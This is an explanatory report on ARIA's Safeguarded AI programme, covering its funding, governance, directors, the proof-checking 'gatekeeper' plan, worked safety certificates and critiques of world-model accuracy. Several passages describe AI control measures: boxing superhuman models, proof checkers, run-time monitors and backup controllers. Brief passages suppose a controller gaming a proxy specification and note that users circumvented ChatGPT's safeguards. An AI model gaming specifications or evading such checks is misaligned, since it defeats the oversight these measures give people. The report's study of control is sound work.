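# ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: public money behind a single AI safety research plan

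## What is ARIA, and how did one person come to direct £59 million?

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds high-risk science and technology. Work began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, a software engineer who usually goes by "davidad", wanted to find out whether mathematical proof could limit the harm an AI system might do in charge of something like a power grid. His plan centred on a "gatekeeper", a procedure that lets an AI system act only once a computer has checked a proof of its safety. ARIA dropped a large part of that plan in November 2025, and in May 2026 a second director, Nora Ammann, rewrote the rest to target secure software first.

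One person designed the programme, which is unusual for academic grants. In *responsive funding*, researchers propose their own questions and the funder chooses among them. In *directed funding*, the funder writes a research plan first and then looks for teams to carry out its parts. Safeguarded AI is directed, so academics and companies competed for funding to carry out parts of a plan that Dalrymple had already written.

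### Why the UK created ARIA

The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, 2022) trace the idea for ARIA to December 2019, when the government promised long-term money for "visionary high-risk, high-payoff" research alongside the existing system. In July 2020 ministers set the amount at £800 million and named the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) as the model. ARPA is the defence funder that paid for the forerunner of the internet.

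ARPA typically gives a programme manager a large technical goal and wide freedom over how to spend money in pursuit of it. The manager coordinates many separate projects and can change the plan along the way. The department wanted ARIA to work like this, and expected only "a small fraction" of the goals to succeed. It hoped to get some value from the failures too, for example when scientists pursuing one technology discover another.

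### What the Act grants

ARIA's legal basis is the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022), which the UK Parliament passed on 24 February 2022. Under section 3, the Act's best-known provision, ARIA "may give particular weight" to the large benefits that research with a high risk of failure could bring, but does not have to. Section 3 took effect on 25 January 2023. Matt Clifford, then ARIA's chair, put it more strongly in his last annual letter, writing that the Act "mandates" a high appetite for risk. He resigned in September 2026 after joining the AI company Anthropic, as Stan (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*.

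Section 8 of the Act protects ARIA from early closure. Ministers may dissolve it by regulation, but not until ten years after the Act passed, in February 2032. Even then, they must first consult ARIA and win a vote in both Houses. ARIA's funding has no such protection. The Secretary of State "may" make grants to it, but no clause sets a minimum, so a government could withhold funding well before it could dissolve ARIA by regulation.

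Ministers have few formal ways to steer the research. The Secretary of State appoints the chair and the other outside board members, except the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who sits by right. The chair appoints the executives, and the Secretary of State may block an appointment only on grounds of national security. The Secretary of State may also give ARIA binding orders on those grounds. The Act gives ministers no specific power to choose programmes or projects. In a 2021 answer (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*), the department said it would set no specific criteria for ARIA's strategic funding decisions or for programme managers' goals. Ministers' widest remaining power is to attach conditions to ARIA's grant. The department described these conditions as the usual rules on handling public money, though the Act's wording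 would allow more.

ARIA is not subject to freedom-of-information requests because Parliament did not add it to the public authorities covered by the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The Act that created ARIA contains no clause exempting it, though people often say it does. Its schedule of changes to other laws reflects ARIA's absence from the 2000 Act. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy explained that, for purposes such as data protection and income tax, the law treats ARIA "in the same way as" a public authority under the 2000 Act, which would be unnecessary if ARIA were one. Someone who wants to see how reviewers scored a losing bid therefore has no right to request this under the 2000 Act.

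ARIA is still subject to other forms of scrutiny. It must keep public records, the Parliamentary Ombudsman can investigate it, and the Comptroller and Auditor General audits its accounts each year for Parliament. In November 2025 ARIA (2025) answered a request under the Environmental Information Regulations, a separate law. ARIA (2024) also promised prospective applicants that it would publish what it spends and with whom, but this is a policy, and ARIA decides how much detail to give. The Act also exempted ARIA from the main public procurement regulations of the time, so it could place contracts without following the usual tendering rules.

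### The budget

ARIA was slow to start spending its first £800 million, but then sped up. According to ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026), spending rose from £30.7 million in 2024–25 to £152.3 million in 2025–26. By the end of March 2026 it had 86 staff, 15 programmes and active research agreements worth £514.1 million.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which now sponsors ARIA, plans to keep increasing the agency's budget. DSIT (2025) set aside £184 million for 2025–26, £220 million for 2026–27, and £400 million by 2029–30. The total for the four years from April 2026 is £1.22 billion. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, should receive about thirty times as much over those four years.

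The £59 million is modest next to these sums, at about 7% of the original £800 million. It looks larger within AI safety, where the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, had a budget of £66 million for 2025–26.

### How a programme begins

Each ARIA programme starts with its director. When Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive, recruited the first programme directors, he began by asking what they would do with £50 million to change the future of the UK, as he told PoliticsHome in *Thinking allowed*. Directors usually serve three years, with a possible extension of two, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). ARIA keeps the term short because it wants directors to cut weak projects quickly and programmes to survive a change of director.

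Once appointed, the director picks an "opportunity space", ARIA's name for a neglected area of research that looks ready for a breakthrough. Dalrymple's was called Mathematics for Safe AI. The director publishes a description of it, collects comments from researchers, and then writes a programme thesis, a public argument for what ARIA should build and why. ARIA's leadership, advised by a panel of outside experts, must approve the programme before the director can invite applications for funding.

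*Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple's (2024) thesis, opens with the three tests ARIA sets for a programme. The capability it pursues should change people's view of what is possible or valuable, have the potential for very large social and economic returns, and be unlikely to come about without ARIA. The last test is the hardest to check, before or after the programme, because nobody can observe what would happen without ARIA's funding.

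Dalrymple published the first version of the plan in February 2024 and revised parts of it in response to public comments. Some readers doubted that the tools would suit real industries, so he moved the first call for work on applications from last to second, early enough for its findings to shape the tools. He also added a section on cooperation with other countries. The central idea, proofs of safety that a machine can check, did not change.

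The director also influences which bids are funded. According to ARIA, reviewers with no conflict of interest score each proposal independently of the director, who then makes the final recommendations with the whole programme in mind. These recommendations might differ from a simple ranking by score. The director can later stop a project and move its money elsewhere. The Act permits this arrangement because it allows ARIA to delegate any of its functions to an authorised member of staff.

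Dalrymple directs the £59 million in the sense that he chose the problem, wrote the plan and had the leading say over who would carry it out, but ARIA's leadership approved the programme and could also agree to change it. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gave the budget as £59 million over four years, of which the first call offered £3.5 million.

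### The people

Before joining ARIA, Dalrymple worked as a senior software engineer at Twitter and helped invent the cryptocurrency Filecoin. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, he had spent five years working out how mathematics could make AI trustworthy. He led the programme for almost three years, including the time he spent designing it, and became its technical adviser in early 2026.

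Ammann, who succeeded him, had founded PIBBSS, a research organisation later renamed Principles of Intelligence, which brings researchers from fields such as neuroscience and physics to the study of intelligent behaviour. In 2024 she stepped down as its director to work under Dalrymple as technical specialist, as she announced in *New executive team and board PIBBSS*. She had therefore helped run the programme from the start before taking it over. Her current position is less clear. At the beginning of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still carried the news of her appointment but, without explanation, no longer listed her in the programme team.

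Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, joined the programme as scientific director in August 2024. ARIA's team lists from June and December 2026 don't include him, so his role has probably ended, though neither gives an end date.

Gur was ARIA's chief executive until 1 February 2026, and Kathleen Fisher took over the next day. Fisher came from DARPA, where she had created the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, which used mathematical proof to protect military software from hackers. Her field is close to the one Safeguarded AI turned towards in 2026. ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning work before she arrived, and it attributes the later turn to the speed of AI progress.

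### Alignment, verification and proof

*AI alignment* is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend, including when it becomes more capable than the people who supervise it. The worry is greatest for *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers mostly look for dangerous behaviour by testing. They ask a model many questions, or have skilled users try to provoke it into doing something harmful. Dalrymple objected that testing can prove there is a problem, but passing the tests is little evidence of how a model will respond to inputs nobody tried.

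*Formal verification* means proving, with mathematics that a machine can check, that a system has a stated property in every case its model covers. As a toy example, suppose a water tank holds 10 units. At most 1 unit flows in each minute, and whenever a minute begins with the level above 8, a controller opens a drain that removes 2 units over that minute. A short proof can show that the tank never overflows if it starts at 9 or below.

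There are two cases for any minute that begins with the level at 9 or below. If the level is above 8, the drain is open and the level falls by at least 1. If it is at 8 or below, the drain is shut and the level rises by at most 1, to no more than 9. Either way, the next minute also begins at 9 or below, and so does every minute after it. This proves that the limit holds across an endless number of possible histories, which no amount of testing could do.

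The example also contains the main ingredients of Dalrymple's plan. The rules for inflow and drainage are a *world model*, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. "The tank never overflows" is a *safety specification*, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The proof is only as good as these two. If a storm brings in 3 units a minute, the tank overflows even though the reasoning is still valid.

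For a real power grid or operating system, the proof may be too long for anyone to read carefully. A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical, so the checker can be small enough for experts to examine closely. If an AI system wrote the proof, nobody has to trust the AI, because a bad argument will fail the check. Ammann noted in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis, that people then have to trust the specifications and assumptions instead, and still need to inspect them.

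### Timeline

- February 2024: Dalrymple publishes the first version of the programme thesis.
- Spring 2024: ARIA launches Safeguarded AI with £59 million and opens the first call for funding. Work begins in the middle of the year.
- November 2025: ARIA (2025) announces that it has stopped the selection of a team for the machine-learning work, for which it had set aside £18 million.
- Early 2026: Ammann succeeds Dalrymple as programme director. In May she publishes the second version of the thesis.
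- Second half of 2026: ARIA backs eight projects on provably secure software and hardware with £22 million.
- End of 2027: the programme is due to finish.

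## What did the original plan propose to build?

Dalrymple wanted to build tools that would turn a powerful but unreliable AI model into one people could trust with a single important job. An engineer at an electricity company, for example, would use them to describe the power grid, set a limit on the chance of serious harm, and train an AI system to balance supply and demand within that limit. By the end of the programme, he hoped to demonstrate the approach in at least one narrow field, with an AI system that was more effective and more robust than existing methods.

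### Why testing was not enough

Dalrymple reduced the two usual kinds of test to simple rules. In an *evaluation*, the model ships if the share of unsafe answers to a finite set of questions is below a threshold. In *red-teaming*, it ships if skilled users fail to provoke an unsafe answer.

Both leave out the inputs that nobody tried. The public can type in a practically unlimited number of prompts. Users can also connect a model to software that repeatedly calls it on its own answers, which creates more untested conditions.

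Clean test results do provide some evidence that a system is reliable. If a system fails at random once in 10,000 uses on average, it has only about a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. A tester who sees no failures in 30,000 tests can therefore be fairly confident that the system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, as long as real use resembles the tests.

That condition is hard to meet, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argued with the example of self-driving cars. If a car drives a million miles without its test driver having to step in, it probably fails less than once per million miles. But if other motorists get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, that rate may no longer hold. The problem is worse when people are trying to break the system. Users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day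 of its release, even though testers had spent months on it.

Dalrymple wanted a guarantee of a different form:

> For every initial condition C in a family I, the probability that the trajectory is unsafe is at most p.

An initial condition is a possible starting state of the AI system's surroundings, such as the weather and the state of the grid's equipment on a given morning. The family I contains all the starting states the guarantee covers, of which there can be infinitely many. The trajectory is everything that happens next, including what the AI system does and how the grid responds.

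Dalrymple's test is much stricter than a limit on the average failure rate because it applies to every starting state. Suppose an AI system is perfectly safe in 9,999 of 10,000 equally likely starting states and certain to cause a blackout in the remaining one. Its average failure rate is 1 in 10,000, which might satisfy an evaluator, but it fails Dalrymple's test for any p below 100%.

Few researchers were working on guarantees like this, and Dalrymple thought this was because most considered them impossible or impractical. He matched each area of the programme to one of these doubts. The tooling area would challenge the claim that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. The machine-learning area would address the objection that, even with a specification, it would cost too much to train an AI system that provably met it. The applications area had to show that somebody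 would use the result even though ordinary AI was available.

### The gatekeeper, step by step

For a power grid, the gatekeeper would work roughly like this:

1. Several copies of a frontier model, each with extra training for its task, help to write the world model. One talks to grid engineers, another reads scientific papers, and others work from spreadsheets, technical drawings or sensor data. A separate copy discusses risks and benefits with the people the system would affect, and helps to turn their conclusions into a numerical safety specification.
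2. Each suggestion takes the form of a "patch", a small change to a shared record. People review every patch before accepting it, much as programmers review changes to important software.
3. Developers train an AI system to run the grid, using a form of trial-and-error learning that favours systems whose behaviour is easy to prove things about.
4. Another AI model searches for a proof that the trained system meets the specification in every condition the world model covers.
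5. A proof checker, which has its own proof of correctness, accepts or rejects the result. If it accepts, the company can deploy exactly the system that the proof describes. If it rejects, the developers go back to training or look for a better proof.

Dalrymple trusted some of these AI models more than others. In his workflow diagram, the models that help write the world model and specification stay at roughly human level, while the system that runs the grid and the model that searches for proofs are "potentially strongly superhuman". ARIA made the same distinction in its April 2025 call for a machine-learning team, which described the advanced AI as unsafe to deploy directly. Developers would keep it in a secure "box" and take out only finished solutions and their certificates.

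Drawing the line there makes sense because the checker will catch a false proof from a superhuman model but does not check the world model. If a patch to the world model understates how fast power lines heat up, only the human reviewers can catch the mistake, so it helps if the models writing the patches are no more capable than the reviewers.

The running software could also differ from the mathematical function in the proof, because a real computer rounds its numbers and may have bugs. As a stretch goal, Dalrymple wanted the tools to turn a neural network into a program, with high assurance that the program computed exactly the function in the proof.

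### Which harms count

A grid controller should not take the blame for a storm that would have cut off the same hospital anyway. Dalrymple's sample specification therefore compares what happens under the AI system with what would have happened if it had done nothing:

> The probability that somebody is harmed under the AI controller, but would not have been if it had done nothing, must be below 1 in 10,000.

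To evaluate this, the world model has to simulate each possible future twice, keeping the weather, equipment faults, customer demand and everything else uncertain the same both times. In the first run the AI controller is in charge, and in the second it does nothing. The future counts against the AI system if at least one person comes to harm in the first run but not in the second.

Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely futures. In 50 of them a storm harms somebody whatever the controller does, and in five others the controller's own mistake harms somebody. Only those five count, so the probability that the controller causes harm is 0.00005 and the system passes.

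The specification gives no credit for harm that the AI system prevents. If a controller saved people in 1,000 of those futures and hurt somebody else in 20, its score would be 0.0002 and it would fail. This rule is closer to a doctor's duty to do no harm than to a calculation of overall benefit. A controller that does nothing gets a perfect score, so the workflow also needs a specification of success at the task.

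The result depends heavily on what "doing nothing" means. If a grid would collapse without a controller, almost everybody is harmed in the second run, so almost anything the AI system does would satisfy the specification. Engineers would have to choose a more sensible comparison, such as the control methods already in use.

They would also have to define "harm" mathematically. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the word is vague and that a convenient substitute may fail once an AI system optimises for it. If the specification only counts power cuts longer than ten minutes, a controller could learn to cause many nine-minute ones. They think narrow tasks are easier to specify than open-ended ones. A safe distance between vehicles, for example, is much easier to define than harmful advice from a chatbot.

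A method for making AI systems meet any specification would also work for bad specifications, which Dalrymple called a substantial risk. He wanted the people affected to have a say in the specifications, and he planned to keep most of the machine-learning work secret while making the modelling tools public.

### A language for many kinds of model

People and AI systems need a language in which to write a world model. In computing, an *ontology* lists the kinds of things in a domain, such as power stations, cables and customers, and the ways they can relate to one another. Early AI researchers hoped to write out such knowledge by hand. Dalrymple thought this could not work for the real world. He cited *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that the world is endlessly complex and that researchers should build general methods for capturing its complexity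 rather than describe it by hand.

Dalrymple therefore asked for a *meta-ontology*, a common framework in which people and AI systems can write many different models. Differential equations are a familiar example. They don't specify what exists, but people can use them to describe systems as different as a cooling engine and a growing population.

A power grid would need several kinds of mathematical model. Differential equations suit the flow of electricity, but a sudden equipment failure is better described as a random jump from one state to another, and a queue of repair jobs needs a third kind of model. The controller may be a neural network with millions of parameters. In its first call for proposals, in April 2024, ARIA listed more than 20 kinds of model that it hoped a single language could express.

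The models also had to fit together. Models of two regional grids, for example, must use the same figure for the power flowing through the cable between them. A grid may switch from normal operation to an emergency mode with different rules. The output of one model may change the inputs of another, as when a lockdown in an epidemic model changes the demand for electricity. ARIA hoped the language might do for uncertain knowledge what Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970 did for databases, where it led to the query language SQL. ARIA cared more about short descriptions than fast computation, which makes sense if people have to audit every line.

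Dalrymple wanted the first demonstrations to be in fields that scientists already understood and could measure well, where the difficulty was mostly the number of parts to model. He ruled out problems in which tiny differences in starting conditions make predictions unreliable, although his list of candidates included weather prediction, the textbook example of such a problem.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

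An engineer can estimate the chance that a transformer fails this year from the records of thousands of similar transformers, but nobody has records like that for what a hostile government will do to the grid. Economists call this second kind of uncertainty *Knightian*, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk. Dalrymple wanted the language to handle both, because some sets of possibilities come with no probabilities, and there may be no neutral way to assign them.

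A world model can therefore describe a set of probability distributions instead of one. Engineers might say that the chance of a fault is somewhere between 1% and 3%, without claiming that any value in the range is more likely than another. The proof must show that the system meets its limit for every value in the range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way. Nobody can write an accurate and readable model of a person, but engineers can list the things a person might do and require the system to be safe whichever one the person chooses.

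The more possibilities the engineers allow for, the harder it is for any controller to pass, and if they allow for everything, no controller will pass.

Combining the two kinds of uncertainty also creates a mathematical problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a storm hits the north or the south of a grid, and a saboteur attacks one of the two. If the saboteur has to choose before the toss, storm and sabotage strike the same region half the time. If the saboteur can wait for the result, they can strike the same region every time. The order of events therefore changes the worst case, whereas the order of two independent coin tosses would make no difference. This dependence on order makes it awkward to write such models as computer programs, and participants at the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, wondered whether they could reformulate the mathematics to avoid it.

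### A certificate worked in full

A *certificate* is evidence that a system meets its specification, in a form that a simple program can check. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof. The certificate for the water tank described earlier ruled out an overflow altogether. The following example is a certificate for a probability.

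In a simplified example, a controller manages the load on a substation, measured in whole units. The load starts at 3, and every minute it rises by one unit with probability 0.2 or falls by one unit with probability 0.8. It has no floor, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic simple. A load of 10 is unsafe, and the specification requires the chance of ever reaching it to be below 1 in 10,000.

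Simulation cannot settle the question, because the load has infinitely many possible histories and each of them goes on forever. The certificate is a formula that gives every load level x a danger score:

> V(x) = 4⁻⁽¹⁰⁻ˣ⁾

The score is 1 at level 10 and falls by a factor of four with each level below that. At the starting level of 3 it is 4⁻⁷, or 1/16,384.

The formula is useful because the score stays the same on average. When the load rises by one unit, the score becomes four times as large. When the load falls by one unit, the score shrinks to a quarter. The expected score after one minute is therefore

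> 0.2 × 4V(x) + 0.8 × V(x)/4 = 0.8V(x) + 0.2V(x) = V(x).

If the process stops when the load reaches 10, the score stays at 1 from then on. The average score over all possible histories is still 1/16,384 after any number of minutes. Every history that has reached 10 has a score of 1, and no history has a score below zero. So at most 1 in 16,384 histories can have reached 10, because a larger share would push the average above 1/16,384. The chance of ever reaching 10 is therefore at most 4⁻⁷, or about 0.00006, and the controller meets its limit.

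If the load starts at 4, the score is 4⁻⁶, or about 0.00024, which is over the limit. A better certificate would not help, because in this example the score is the exact probability, not just an upper bound. In any history that never reaches 10, the load keeps drifting down and its score shrinks towards zero, so the whole average comes from the histories that do reach 10.

Once somebody has proved the general theorem, the proof checker only has to confirm for each problem that the score is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe level, does not rise on average from any safe level, and starts below the limit. Mathematicians call a score that never rises on average a *supermartingale*, and Dalrymple hoped the new language would support certificates based on versions of this idea, among others.

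Someone searching for a certificate might have tried other formulas. Replacing 4 with 2 gives a valid certificate, because the score still falls on average, by a fifth each minute. But it only proves that the chance is below 2⁻⁷, or about 0.008, which is too weak to meet the limit even though the controller is safe. Replacing 4 with 5 lowers the starting score to about 0.00001, but the checker would reject the formula because the score then rises by 16% a minute on average, so the low starting score proves nothing.

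A real grid has thousands of interacting quantities, so a simple formula is unlikely to work. One option is to train a neural network to produce the score and then check that it has the required properties. Ammann later described such "neural certificates" as a promising approach for systems where nobody could write a certificate by hand.

The same example can include Knightian uncertainty. Suppose the engineers don't know the chance that the load rises, only that it is never more than 0.2 and may change from minute to minute. The score still can't rise on average, so the certificate holds. But if the chance of a rise is really 0.25, the probability of reaching 10 from level 3 is 3⁻⁷, or about 0.00046, more than four times the limit. A small error in one number in the world model can therefore invalidate the safety guarantee even when the proof is correct.

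The example leaves out the counterfactual clause in Dalrymple's specification, so it counts every overload, including any that would have happened if the controller had done nothing. A controller that passes this stricter test would also pass with the clause included. A controller that starts at level 4 fails the stricter test, but it could meet Dalrymple's specification if at least three in five of its overloads would have happened anyway.

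### How to get a controller that passes

A neural network trained only to perform well will rarely come with a proof that it is safe. Dalrymple suggested several ways to train one that comes with such a proof.

In *counterexample-guided training*, the developers use failed proofs to improve the controller. A controller normally learns in simulation, mostly under common conditions, so the rare combination that causes a disaster may never come up. When the verifier cannot prove that the controller is safe, it looks for conditions in which the specification fails, such as a cold, windless evening just after a power station has shut down. The developers add those conditions to the training and try again. The cycle ends when the verifier finds a proof, which may never happen.

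Another approach is to check each action while the system is running. Dalrymple took this idea from the "black-box simplex architecture", a design by the computer scientist Usama Mehmood and colleagues. It pairs the main controller with a simpler backup controller that only keeps the system safe. Whenever the main controller proposes an action, the verifier checks whether the backup could still very likely return the system to safety afterwards. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, or if the check takes too long, the backup takes over. This is safe because the previous check has already shown that the backup can very likely recover from the current state.

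Because the proof depends only on the backup, the main controller can be as capable and opaque as its developers like. In its first call for proposals, ARIA described training backup controllers as the most promising way to get certifiable AI systems.

Suppose the process in the substation example, with its 0.2 chance of a rise, describes the load under the backup controller. The certificate covers the backup whenever it takes over at level 3 or below. At level 2, the main controller can therefore do anything that raises the load by at most one unit. At level 3, the verifier blocks any action that might raise the load to 4, and the backup takes over.

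In the water tank, each safe minute guaranteed that the next would be safe, so the proof held forever. Here, there is a small risk of failure each time the backup takes over, and these risks add up. The risk is at most 0.00006 for one takeover at level 3. If the main controller regains control and the backup has to take over at level 3 again, the bound on the combined risk is about 0.00012, which is over the limit. A guarantee of this kind needs a time limit or a cap on the number of handovers. In a revision of the thesis later in 2024, Dalrymple asked for guarantees over a finite period.

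He also proposed using the verifier as a "shield" during training, so that the controller never practises actions the verifier would reject. After deployment, the same tools could compare sensor readings with the world model and warn operators if the real grid behaved in ways the model did not allow.

### The wider family of guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared in May 2024, three months after the thesis. Dalrymple and Joar Skalse, a computer scientist at Oxford, led the writing. Their 15 co-authors included Bengio, Ammann, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. At the UK government's 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark had discovered how similar their ideas were.

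Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification should reflect the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should overestimate the danger where it can't be exact. The verifier determines how well the AI system meets the specification, according to the world model.

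In the formal version of the definition, the specification assigns each combination of controller and world model a number between 0 and 1. For the substation, this number is the probability that the load ever reaches 10. The verifier only has to return a range that contains the number, here 0 to 0.00006. The system counts as guaranteed safe if that range falls within what the specification permits, here anything below 0.0001.

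The definition covers a wide range of methods, which the paper ranks by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the proof covers every possible world |
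| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to define | 7: everything that people might want in any situation |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 6: an estimate that would become correct with unlimited computing time | 10: a true upper limit on risk, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Researchers who work on this family of approaches disagree about where the world model should come from. Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro hoped to derive models from the laws of physics, and to build hardware that provably follows its specification. Bengio wanted neural networks to learn a range of possible theories from data and track how likely each one is. Dalrymple's plan, in which AI systems draft models for experts to audit, lies between the two.

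Dalrymple and colleagues also considered doing without a separate world model. Researchers would instead try to understand an AI system's inner workings well enough to prove directly that it is safe. They saw reason to expect this to be harder, since a model of the world may be simpler than an AI system that acts well in it. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, but nobody can write down everything that a strong player knows. They left the question open and thought the answer might differ between fields. They also wanted testing to continue alongside their own methods, since nobody knew how soon dangerous AI systems would arrive.

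During 2024, Dalrymple relaxed his plan's requirement for verifiers. He first asked for proofs that the risk was below a certain limit, which is level 9 on the paper's scale. He later accepted anything from level 7 to level 9, because he was not sure that proofs would be feasible. A level 7 verifier searches hard for failures and estimates the risk. With unlimited computing time the estimate would eventually become correct, but nobody can say how far off it is when the computer stops.

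Level 7 still meets the paper's definition of guaranteed-safe AI, which allows guarantees that hold only in the long run. But Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where the possible error is known at every stage. In the April 2025 call, ARIA invited bidders for the machine-learning work to consider either proof certificates or the weaker level 7 estimates.

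## Can a proof about a model keep a real system safe?

The proofs in Dalrymple's plan are about a world model, but the controller acts in the real world. Most published criticism of guaranteed-safe AI starts from this difference. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had a guarantee that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but they had no guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the software from running.

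Ammann replied to Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which she wrote before she took over the programme. She thought the approach deserved serious investment and that none of the objections she had met undermined the case for it, though she did not claim that it would definitely succeed.

Dickson also thought its advocates were promising failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé answered that the approach doesn't depend on this, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. He is right about Dalrymple's plan, but a limit of 1 in 10,000 is still very hard to meet, as the substation example shows.

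### The world model may be wrong

The substation certificate assumes that the load rises with probability 0.2 each minute. It puts the chance of ever reaching the unsafe level of 10, starting from 3, at about 0.00006, and the limit is 0.0001. If the true chance of a rise is p, and p is below a half, the chance of reaching 10 from level 3 is (p/(1 − p))⁷. For a true value of 0.3, this is

> (0.3/0.7)⁷ = (3/7)⁷ ≈ 0.0027,

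which is some 27 times the permitted limit.

The certificate would still pass the checker, because the checker confirms only that the danger score does not rise on average in the model, which still contains the figure 0.2. In the real substation, the score would rise by 37.5% a minute on average.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that engineers should build their doubts into the model. If they are unsure about 0.2, they can require the proof to hold for any chance of a rise up to 0.25. The limit then holds only from level 1 or below, so caution costs operating room:

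| Highest chance of a rise that the model allows | Worst-case chance of reaching 10 from level 3 | Highest starting level that meets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00006 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.00046 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.0027 | None from 0 upwards |
| 0.5 | 1 | None |

Ammann calls a cautious model of this kind a "sound overapproximation". It can be imprecise as long as it is never wrong. For example, a model can correctly show that the temperature will stay below 50 without predicting its exact value. For the same reason, she argues, engineers don't need the complete data on starting conditions that Dickson thought a proof would require.

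The range is still a claim about the world, though. If the engineers allow for values up to 0.25 and the true value is 0.3, the guarantee still fails. Setting an upper limit is easier than finding the exact number, but it still requires evidence. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build such models and have them remain useful. That goes too far for a substation with years of load records, where a sensible range may be narrow, but it is more plausible for systems that change quickly or face adversaries.

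Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for how doubt about the model weakens a safety guarantee. If a proof shows that a controller is safe for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, the controller will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A day has 1,440 one-minute steps, so a one-in-a-million chance of error each minute leaves up to a 0.14% chance that the guarantee fails that day, which is 14 times a limit of 1 in 10,000. To get under the limit, the model would need less than one chance in 14 million of being wrong each minute. Fourteen million minutes is about 27 years, so even decades of records from one substation could not confirm that the model is this accurate. Dalrymple wanted proofs because testing covers too little, but establishing the model's accuracy still requires testing.

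Errors can also enter through the sensors. If 0.2 is right but a faulty sensor reads 3 when the load is 5, the chance of an overload is 4⁻⁵, about ten times the limit. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that a system that predicts accurately can still make unsafe decisions because of mistakes in observation, memory or planning.

Ammann's further line of defence is run-time monitoring, in which a backup controller takes over when sensor readings disagree with the model. In the substation, a monitor that counted rises in load would be slow. The model predicts about 20 rises over 100 minutes, while a true chance of 0.3 would produce about 30. If the model were right, 30 or more rises would still occur about 1% of the time, so that count would be suspicious but not conclusive. With a true chance of 0.3, a load that does climb from 3 to 10 takes only 17 or 18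 minutes on average. The monitor would therefore have to react to the load itself, perhaps by handing over to the backup at level 5. This helps only if the backup's own proof does not assume the same wrong probability.

The commenter who found the models risible liked run-time monitoring, but thought it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This isn't quite right, since an engineer can trust the proof and still doubt that the model matches the real system. But the complaint is fair to the name "guaranteed safe", because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate.

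Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have already used this gap to break into formally verified systems, by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The provable hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to build would help, but it would still rest on assumptions, though at a lower level where the physics is better understood.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer their approach to one with hidden assumptions, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are accurate enough for the limit. They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would need accurate models, so accurate models must be possible. But auditors can't inspect a model inside a neural network, and a model accurate enough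 for a dangerous plan to work once may not be accurate enough for a safety proof, which has to cover every case.

Researchers hope to have AI systems learn models that people can analyse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to methods for learning a simplified model along with a measure of its error, and proposes that the system correct the model as it gains experience. These corrections should help when conditions change gradually, but they offer less protection against a rare event that does damage the first time it happens.

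### What the choice of test problems concedes

Dalrymple avoided much of the objection by limiting the first demonstrations to problems his thesis described as "known in principle" and "predictable in principle". He also wanted problems in several sizes, from almost trivial to beyond current methods, so that researchers could find the largest problems the tools could handle.

These rules are sensible for a first demonstration, but they show that the method depends on science that other people have already done. A success with a power grid would be weak evidence about problems where experts disagree on how the system works. Some candidates on Dalrymple's list, such as R&D planning and robots that work among people, would have been unlikely to meet his criteria. He also asked that specifications during the programme focus on harm that starts inside the system, which puts less weight on outside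 threats such as sabotage.

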